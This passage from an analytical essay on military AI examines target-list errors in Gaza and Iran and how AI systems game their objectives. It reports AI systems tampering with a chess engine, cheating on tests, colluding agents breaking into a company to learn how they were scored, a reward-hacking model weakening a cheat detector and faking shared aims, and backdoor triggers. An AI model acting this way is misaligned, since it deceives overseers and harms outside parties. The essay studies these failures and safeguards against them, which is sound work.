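Lowering the threshold changes the error rate as well as the number of names. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the 10,000 highest-scoring people and 20% of the next 10,000 are not militants. If the army doubles its list from 10,000 to 20,000, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 500 to 2,500. An accuracy test done at the higher threshold would not detect these increases.

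According to Abraham's sources, army staff tested Lavender by checking several hundred names by hand. They found that about 90% had links to Hamas, and then approved the system for wide use. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Some reportedly shared a name or nickname with a militant, or had taken over a militant's old phone. Others were police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters.

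Officers could have caught these mistakes, but the sources said they mostly acted as a "rubber stamp". One said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, long enough to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would also miss most of the errors it was meant to catch, since a male civil defence worker or a teenage boy with his uncle's old phone would pass it.

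Some of the gravest allegations are about policy. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man returned home, often to his family. Even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly, strikes under these rules would still have killed their wives and children.

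The IDF disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said nobody takes a list of people to attack from it. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of every strike. These statements don't rule out a database that ranks people, but they conflict with the claim that officers could treat a machine's output as an order.

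Outsiders can't settle this without records the IDF has not released, showing how many marked people the army attacked, what scores those people had, and how often officers refused to approve an attack. The 10% error rate comes from a secondhand account of an internal test, and "links to Hamas" may be a looser standard than being a fighter whom the army could lawfully target. The similar accounts from six insiders are substantial evidence of pressure and hasty checks in some units, but weaker evidence about the whole campaign.

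### American targeting in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged that US forces used Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Maven, working with Claude, suggested and ranked targets, gave their coordinates, and helped evaluate the strikes afterwards (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

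US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Both countries had spent months or years preparing their target lists, so this rate does not show how long anyone had to check each target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* considers the campaign's scale and pace more novel than its use of AI.

A strike on the first day destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of the available evidence comes from unnamed officials and satellite images.

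#### The data

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, and the school got its own entrances. Its walls were later painted blue and pink. But people briefed on the investigation told the New York Times (2026) that the code the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command, which ran the war, still labelled the building a military target.

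A US government analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, an official told the Associated Press, but this information never reached the people who developed targets. The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, attributes the failure to a missed note and computer systems that didn't share information.

It remains unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who thought the base had probably been on a human-made list for years. They said the military currently uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because searching the internet or comparing old and new satellite pictures would have revealed the school.

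That is plausible for software instructed to look for schools. Software that only ranked the entries in the agency's database would have kept the wrong label and might have added a priority and an exact coordinate to it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also treats AI's role in the strike as unsettled.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that US forces had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that the mission saw "reasonable grounds" for treating the strike as indiscriminate, and therefore as an American war crime. This fits the account of the bad label, since someone can deliberately aim at a building while believing it to be something else. Whether the attackers took enough care to find out what it was is a separate question.

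#### The speed of review

The wrong label need not have led to a strike, because the military's own databases flagged the information as old. Two sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

Yuan (2026), summarising CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts short of time first updated information on the most threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft. This order was reasonable because launchers, unlike naval bases, move. But commanders then approved sites whose information nobody had updated, some of it ten years old, when they could have left those sites until later.

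Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon office that worked on civilian harm. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that US forces must not strike. He said people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. An accurate list might have saved the school, but only if it included the analyst's discovery.

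The military has also been slow to learn from the mistake. According to Cohen, analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. One source linked this to 2025, when such a review contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The general who led the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job. Another official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the case was so serious. If the first source is right, intelligence officers have learned that reporting success is safer for their careers than reporting failure, much as battalion commanders did in Vietnam.

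#### The objective

The campaign as a whole may have had a bad measure of success. Within about a month, US forces had struck around 13,000 targets, and in July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly used up. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded.

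Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". On this view, Maven worked as intended, but leaders mistook its output for success in the war.

Feldstein's diagnosis fits the figures that officials chose to publicise, but it is an outsider's judgement. A general can announce the number of targets struck without using it to plan the next day's strikes. Bombing campaigns also failed to achieve their political aims long before anyone used AI. The Pentagon has not published how Maven ranks targets, so nobody outside can tell whether the ranking formula itself was faulty.

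### Objective, data or policy?

| Case | Would correct facts have prevented the harm? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Body count in Vietnam | Only the false reporting | Objective |
| RYaN | Probably not | A measure of strength used to judge intentions |
| Names wrongly on Lavender's list | Yes | Data, made worse by a lower threshold |
| Civilian deaths allowed for each militant in Gaza | No | Policy |
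| Minab school | Yes | Data, and a policy of striking without updating them |
| Iran campaign as a whole | Probably not | Possibly the objective |

The body count is the clearest case of misspecification. Even an honest count would have rewarded commanders for killing guerrillas instead of winning over their villages. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the Army measured the wrong quantity. People who knew better then gamed the count, so giving a machine more knowledge would not guarantee that it doesn't game its own measure. No one in Moscow wanted to maximise RYaN's risk score, so that case supports a narrower point, that a bad proxy can frighten leaders who only read it.

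Gaza and Minab are harder to classify because a bad objective can also produce bad data. If superiors keep asking for more targets, an officer has less time to check each one and more reason to accept a doubtful one. The label in Minab was false, and correcting it would have saved the school whatever the campaign's goal. Yet the demand for targets helps to explain why commanders ignored the warnings. Hegseth's measures of how fast the Pentagon deploys AI could have a similar effect on the people who test it.

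AI multiplies such mistakes. An army that gets 1% of its targets wrong makes a mistake every two years if it picks 50 targets a year, and one every day if it picks 100 a day. Better software lets an army strike more places, so it may kill more civilians even while its error rate falls. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but the comparison holds only if the number of strikes, like the number of car journeys, stays about the same.

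Speed also leaves less time to notice a pattern. Speedy Express lasted more than five months, long enough for someone to compare the body count with the number of weapons captured while the operation was still going on, though no one in authority acted on the discrepancy. In Iran, US forces struck hundreds more targets before they had confirmed that the building in Minab was a school.

Precise numbers from a machine, such as Lavender's scores and Maven's coordinates, can seem more reliable than they are. Even when a coordinate is correct to the metre, analysts may not know who is inside the building. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, human analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. The software changes quickly, so these figures may be out of date, and the Pentagon has published nothing comparable about its accuracy in Iran.

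The same software could search for signs of a school as easily as for signs of a base. Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them". He thought checking the result afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

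## What do AI systems do when told to win?

Officers in Vietnam inflated body counts to help their careers, but a machine can game a score without any such motive. If its developers keep whichever strategy scores best, they can end up keeping one that nobody intended. Researchers have seen this happen since 1981. Most of their examples come from games and tests because armed forces publish very little about how their own systems behave.

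### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament of *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a naval-style war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget and fight with them. His fleet came from Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb, tested them in simulated battles and kept the useful ones. George Johnson's *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own* (1984) describes the tournament. Most players brought about 20 large, powerful ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle Eurisko's fleet lost 50 ships and its opponent lost all but one, and Lenat went on to win the tournament.

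The organisers changed the rules for 1982, partly to keep fleets mobile. According to Malcolm Gladwell's *How David Beats Goliath* (2009), Eurisko responded by sinking its own damaged ships, which raised the average mobility of the rest. Lenat won again. The organisers told him they would end the tournament if he won a third time, so he retired.

Eurisko won the game, as Lenat wanted. Its tactics would be disastrous for a navy that copied them, because the game's rules put no value on the crews of damaged ships. When the organisers closed one loophole, the program found another, as the drone did in Colonel Hamilton's story. But Lenat helped Eurisko by sorting through its results each morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory.

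Eurisko gamed Lenat's own scoring too. It rated each rule of thumb by the value of the discoveries the rule had contributed to. One rule climbed almost to the highest possible rating, and Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

### Language models in simulated crises

Eurisko searched for ways to win one particular game. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, including histories of wars and theories of deterrence, and can play a war game they have never seen.

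*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by putting copies of each in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country had its own history and aims, and some of those aims clashed with its neighbours'. Every day it could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models in their prompts that their actions would have real consequences. They ran each model ten times in each of three starting situations.

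None of the models significantly reduced tensions over the two weeks, and they built up their armed forces even when the simulation began peacefully. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's choices, which works out at 1.2 per run because the eight countries took several hundred actions in each run. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

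All five models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three more recent models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the leader who was ahead at the deadline won.

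At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a serious but lesser nuclear escalation, and the simulation changed it to all-out war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model ever chose any of them. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

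Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else did. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every time it played another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. A test without deadlines would have made it look like the most restrained of the three models.

### The rules of the games

These results could mean that the models misunderstood what a leader is supposed to protect, or that they understood the game and played it well. Payne's rules suggest the second explanation. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead in territory ended the game. Payne describes territory as a proxy for strategic advantage in general. Nuclear war destroyed some of a side's forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the result.

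One rule gave the players a reason to start using nuclear weapons. On Payne's scale, all-out conventional war counts as 100 and a threat to destroy the enemy's cities as 850. But the threat counted as only 350 until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Against an opponent at 100, it therefore created a gap of 250 before the first nuclear strike and 750 after it. The models never saw these numbers, but they did see how the outcome changed from turn to turn. Some scenarios added to this incentive, including one with a warning that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

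A model that wins this way has achieved what Wiener called a nominal victory on points. Payne's rules were reasonable for studying how models reason, but they would be a terrible way to train a military adviser.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that directly changed an AI player's goal. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps design American nuclear weapons. In their game, AI players led two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear.

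League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of a game's objectives, not because of their disposition. They ran each version of the game only a few times, and they acknowledge that their setup also differed from Payne's in letting players invent moves instead of choosing from a menu. They were answering an essay in War on the Rocks by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the training text, which contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. Panda and Reddie add that nuclear strategists may now have to think about what AI systems will learn from their writing.

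In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a goal that nobody could misread. The prompt told each model to advise a country whose leaders "expect you to WIN" control of a resource. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear weapon. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and launching one against it would win the game immediately, with no retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model was run 30 times in each of three situations and made one decision per run.

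| Model (English prompts) | Launched when losing | Launched when level | Launched when already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

In the last column, the country was going to win anyway, so a launch killed people for almost no gain. GPT-5.2 launched every time. Opus never did, so it behaved as if the objective included a condition that Touchent had left out. But Opus launched nine times out of ten when it was losing, so it usually abandoned that condition when it conflicted with winning.

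Sonnet's launch rate also depended on language. The rate in the last column fell from 40% to zero when Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese. In a follow-up test, he kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to reason in English. The rate rose to 93%, although the instruction had nothing to do with war. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs and lost lives. Touchent thinks this may reflect how Japanese writers discuss nuclear weapons, but he couldn't examine the training data to check.

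Models seem much less likely to use nuclear weapons when nobody tells them to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations, 76 of which were crises that might escalate. They varied the country being advised and the wording, asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. There was no score and no opponent. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

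GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger recent experiments, so its results can be compared:

| Experiment | Goal | Use of nuclear weapons by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a response to a crisis | under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Gain more territory than the opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Gain more territory before time runs out | every game |
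| Touchent, in English | Win, when a launch wins immediately | every run |

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. A game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games with deadlines averaged 11 turns, and a 2% chance of use on each turn would produce at least one use in about 20% of games that long. That could explain the second row but not the third or fourth. The experiments also differ in several other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the goal. League and Dawson propose a study that would, by holding one model and one scenario fixed and varying only the goals and the type of moves over a few hundred runs.

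If League and Dawson are right, AI models have no general tendency to favor nuclear war. That is somewhat reassuring for AI developers but should be less so for armies, because armies give their systems objectives. A model that recommends restraint when asked an open question may recommend something else when told to hold a province and given a deadline.

An army also couldn't rely on one test to show which advice it would get. In Jensen and colleagues' experiment, a model's five answers to the same question about a crisis all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias because it might reflect real differences in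 the two countries' strategies.

### Human players

The experiments by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players, so it isn't clear how much more willing the models were to use nuclear weapons than people would have been.

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The officials chose not to launch, partly because they feared retaliation. Some also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Reputation came up constantly in the output of Payne's models too, but usually as a reason to escalate, to avoid looking weak. In a more recent game that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with 580 people, fear of cyberattacks on nuclear systems gave players no immediate reason to use their weapons first.

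The officials played under different rules. Touchent's rules removed all fear of retaliation, so his models lacked one of the officials' main reasons for restraint. People can also be more aggressive in a game than in life. League and Dawson note that war games give human players a strong bias towards action.

The closest comparison comes from *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same game to two models and to 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The scenario was a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese vessels near Taiwan, with no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. But both models were more likely than the experts to hand some decisions to a new AI weapon. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire automatically, while GPT-4 tended to use it only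 for choosing targets.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested what happened when they left out the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. The share of games in which GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels was 17 percentage points higher with the priorities included, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. This may have been consistent with the order, since firing early might protect Americans, which was the first priority. The president ranked his aims but didn't say how much risk of war he would accept to protect Americans. In Pan and colleagues' terms, he left the weights out, so they were left to the model.

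The models also failed in cruder ways. Whether the researchers described all the simulated players on a team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what either model did. Both models are obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the study to compare experts with models as capable as those of late 2026.

### Cheating at chess and on tests

The models in all these games chose from the moves they had, but models with access to a computer can sometimes change the game itself.

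In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told several models to win against Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. They gave the models ordinary access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 out of 122 attempts and won seven times by doing so, for example by rewriting the record of the pieces' positions. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes tried this too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not trained to reason at length before acting, did so only after the researchers hinted that ordinary play wouldn't work.

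In one attempt, o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that its task was to beat the program, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Its reasoning evidently included the idea of a fair game, but it didn't treat fairness as a requirement. The instruction didn't forbid tampering, and a person facing an unbeatable opponent and an unlocked computer might think that tampering was the intended solution. That defence works for a chess experiment but less well for an order to win a battle, which also doesn't rule out most of the things that a commander would never accept.

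Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, based on 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat on its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

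In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks tended to do more damage with a badly written reward. On Gray Swan's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more cheating. But a military buyer who looked only at price and speed might end up with a model that cheats nearly 80 times as often as another. Even with Astra, an army that assigned 1,000 tasks a day would get about eight cheated results daily if its tasks were as tempting as Gray Swan's, and some of those results might look like excellent work.

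Tests may also understate how often models cheat in real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model cheats less when it detects a test, Gray Swan's figures are too low.

### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them broke into a real company, Hugging Face. The company runs a platform for sharing AI models and had nothing to do with the agents' instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and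 about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. OpenAI reported that five agents had separately used other agents' work to get into its research computers, where they changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

This is much stronger evidence for the worry than any of the games, because it happened outside a simulation and harmed someone who had no part in the test. The agents also seem to have been pursuing an instrumental goal. Knowing how the score works helps with almost any scored task, just as extra processing power would have helped Omohundro's chess robot, so nobody had to give the agents a utility function that rewarded attacking Hugging Face.

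This evidence has limits. METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, and a model's stated reasons aren't always what caused its behaviour. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was already their task. A model that plans truck convoys has less practice at hacking and fewer opportunities to do it. About 500 of the agents on the message board apparently didn't join in, although they were in much the same situation as those that did.

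A military cyber unit would want agents with these skills and would train them in scored exercises. If one of those agents broke into a company in a neutral country to find out how its exercise was being scored, that country could not quickly tell the intrusion from a deliberate attack by the army that owned the agent.

### Does training for harmful work spread?

Armed forces will want models that help with tasks ordinary chatbots refuse, such as planning an ambush. The easiest way to get one is to train a general-purpose model further on examples of those tasks. But training a model to do harm in one area might make it more harmful in others.

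In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't tell the user. They then asked it open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were clearly malicious, including some that said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

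A second version of the experiment matters more for military use. The assistant gave the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it, explaining that they needed it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become malicious in other contexts. The malice in the first version therefore seems to have come from training the model to betray the user, rather than from the flawed code itself.

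Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it with bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and got malicious answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to a pattern of activity inside affected models that also appears when a model processes the words of morally dubious characters. Training the model on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect.

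This evidence suggests that teaching a model to plan lawful attacks need not make it malicious. An officer who asks for a plan to destroy a radar station gets what he asked for, as the students in the security class did. But none of these experiments trained a model on ordinary military work, and the comparison with a computing class might not hold for examples in which people die. It would probably hold least well for examples in which a planner hides civilian deaths from its commander, because those involve the same kind of betrayal as the examples in the original experiment.

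A badly written reward may be the more likely route. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. It learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, and when asked to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time. If the same thing happened to a targeting model trained on a score it could game, the model might deceive the army and weaken its safeguards as well as inflate its score.

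Anthropic's researchers reduced this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those particular tasks. It kept cheating on them, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared, apparently because cheating no longer meant defying its instructions. Military trainers might do something similar by explaining why an exercise permits certain actions. This wouldn't fix the score, so a model that had learned to report dead guerrillas where there were none would keep reporting them.

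Tests can also miss the problem. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the code was flawed only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model answered normally until someone used the phrase, and then it gave malicious answers. An army could create a similar trigger by accident, for instance if all the harmful examples in its training data began with the standard heading of an operational order. Testers who wrote their questions in ordinary English would then approve a model that behaved differently when an officer gave it a real order.

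## What would keep military goals from going wrong?

Testers can miss a fault that appears only when an officer gives a real order, so armies also need ways to limit the harm from undiscovered faults. They can restrict where and when a weapon may attack, build software that treats its instructions as possibly wrong, prove that the software can't do certain things, or require a person to approve the actions it proposes. Most of these methods work well against a machine that malfunctions or exceeds its orders, but they help less when an army wrongly believes that the objective it has set is correct.

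### Limits on area, time and target

The simplest remedy is to give the weapon fewer chances to act on its objective, without changing the objective. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the area and time their commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the attack or request input from an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 that a treaty should also limit the types of target.

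Shrinking the area in which a swarm may attack reduces the number of civilian vehicles it attacks by mistake, even if its software gets no better at recognising them. Suppose a swarm may attack any military vehicle within 10 kilometres of a point, an area of 314 square kilometres. If there is one civilian lorry per square kilometre and the software mistakes one lorry in 100 for a military vehicle, the swarm will attack about three lorries. With a radius of 2 kilometres, the area is about 13 square kilometres and the expected number falls to 0.13. The smaller circle also contains fewer real targets, so this works best when the commander already knows roughly where the enemy is.

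Limiting a weapon to certain types of target leaves fewer decisions to its software. The Harpy drone, for example, looks for radar signals, which few civilian vehicles give off. An enemy can exploit a limit on target type by switching off its radar, or a limit on area by parking just outside it, which gives commanders a reason to loosen both limits.

Limits on area, time or target type don't prevent mistakes made within those limits. The school in Minab was a fixed building on what had once been a naval base, and US forces attacked it on a day they had chosen. Any such limit would have allowed the strike as long as the database listed the building as military.

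Some rules of engagement are easy to turn into hard limits, such as "don't fire north of the river". Others depend on interpretation. Soldiers are often allowed to fire at someone who shows hostile intent, but a man running toward a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing something else. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it doesn't define "excessive" with a number. Anyone who writes this rule as a constraint has to choose one. If an army chose the figure of 20 civilians that Abraham's sources described in Gaza, software that worked as specified would approve a strike expected to kill 19.

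*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying every AI agent to an identified person and checking its acts, as they happen, against legal instruments that software can read. A mission plan could be one of these instruments. Some clauses would be mechanical and others would need interpretation. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority altogether. This would help with orders that have gone out of date and make clear who answers for a mistake. But the clauses that need interpretation would work only as well as the software interprets them, and enemy jamming could stop a revocation from reaching the agent.

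### Treating the written goal as evidence

Hard limits cover dangers that designers think of. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for some of the dangers they don't. The software treats its written reward as evidence of what the designers want, and asks which true aims would have led them to write it:

P(true aim | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true aim) × P(true aim)

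The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is the probability the software assigned to each aim beforehand. The middle term is large for an aim if the written reward would have produced good results by that aim's standard in the situations the designers had in mind when they wrote it.

The staff of the battery with two interceptors valued the airbase at 10 and the town at 1, when they should have valued the town at 6. If they checked these values only in exercises with one missile at a time, the software would have fired both interceptors at that missile whatever value they gave the town, so 1 and 6 would have looked equally good. In that case, their choice of 1 would be no evidence that 6 was wrong.

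When two missiles arrive together for the first time, the software uses several possible values for the town. If it assigns equal probability to 1, 3 and 6, the average is about 3.3. The expected loss is then 3.7 if both interceptors defend the airbase, and 2.7 if one defends the airbase and one defends the town. The software therefore uses one for each, which is also the best plan by the true values.

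Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot that had to cross a map. Its designers had written the reward for maps with dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that took the reward literally would walk through the lava if that was the shortest route. A robot using the new method treated the reward as uninformative about lava, planned for the possibility that lava was very bad, and generally went around it.

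The method assumes that the designers' reward worked well in the situations they checked. If the staff had watched the town go undefended in an exercise with two missiles and still left its value at 1, the software would treat 1 as the intended value. Someone also has to supply the list of possible aims, and if the town's values on that list stop at 1, the software can't arrive at 6. Caution about unfamiliar things is a weakness in war, because an enemy could protect its tanks by painting them an unfamiliar color.

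A general-purpose model doesn't need a formula to work out what an officer probably meant. But o1-preview tampered with the board in a game of chess even though its reasoning included the idea of a fair game. Developers therefore have to train a model both to work out what people want and to act on its best guess.

### What mathematical proof can cover

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never do a particular thing. They state the property mathematically, and other software checks every step of the proof. DARPA tried this on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. One of its computers ran on seL4, an operating-system core of roughly 9,000 lines of code whose developers had proved that it keeps programs separate. DARPA gave a team of hackers full control of one part of that computer, and they couldn't break out to interfere with the flight.

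A proof of this kind could directly address Omohundro's fear. If a planning program can't reach the software that carries stop orders, it can't block them, even when blocking them would advance its objective. An enemy who has taken over the program can't reach that software through it either.

But the proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Nobody can state "this weapon will never hit a school" as a property of a program, because the program has only labels and images to work with. Engineers might instead prove that the program never fires at a building labelled as a school. That proof would still have held in Minab, where missiles hit a school that wasn't labelled as one.

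Omohundro's "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy" would extend proof from single programs to the whole development of AI. The first powerful systems would run only on specified hardware in specified places, use a fixed amount of resources, and be unable to improve themselves. Engineers would prove that the systems could not break these limits. They would then use these systems to help design slightly less restricted ones and prove them safe, and repeat the process.

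The early stages look sensible because engineers can state limits on hardware and resources precisely, and these limits address the drives to acquire resources and make copies. Later stages would be harder because safety depends more on the system's goals as the limits loosen. Someone then has to define harm mathematically, which is the same problem designers had with utility functions.

Omohundro's strategy also takes time. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that completed every stage would lose to an equally capable team that skipped some. A team following the strategy would therefore need a large lead or an agreement with its rivals.

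### What a passed test shows

Testers can run thousands of simulated attacks cheaply, including ones too dangerous to try with real aircraft. On a test range they get real weather and radar, but only a few attempts. Together, simulations and range tests can show whether a weapon obeys its limits in familiar conditions, as the X-62A's flights did.

An enemy makes test results much harder to interpret. Suppose a drone fails in two of 10,000 randomly chosen test scenarios. If the enemy also behaved at random, the drone would fail about once in every 5,000 missions. But an enemy who discovers one of those two scenarios can recreate it on every mission.

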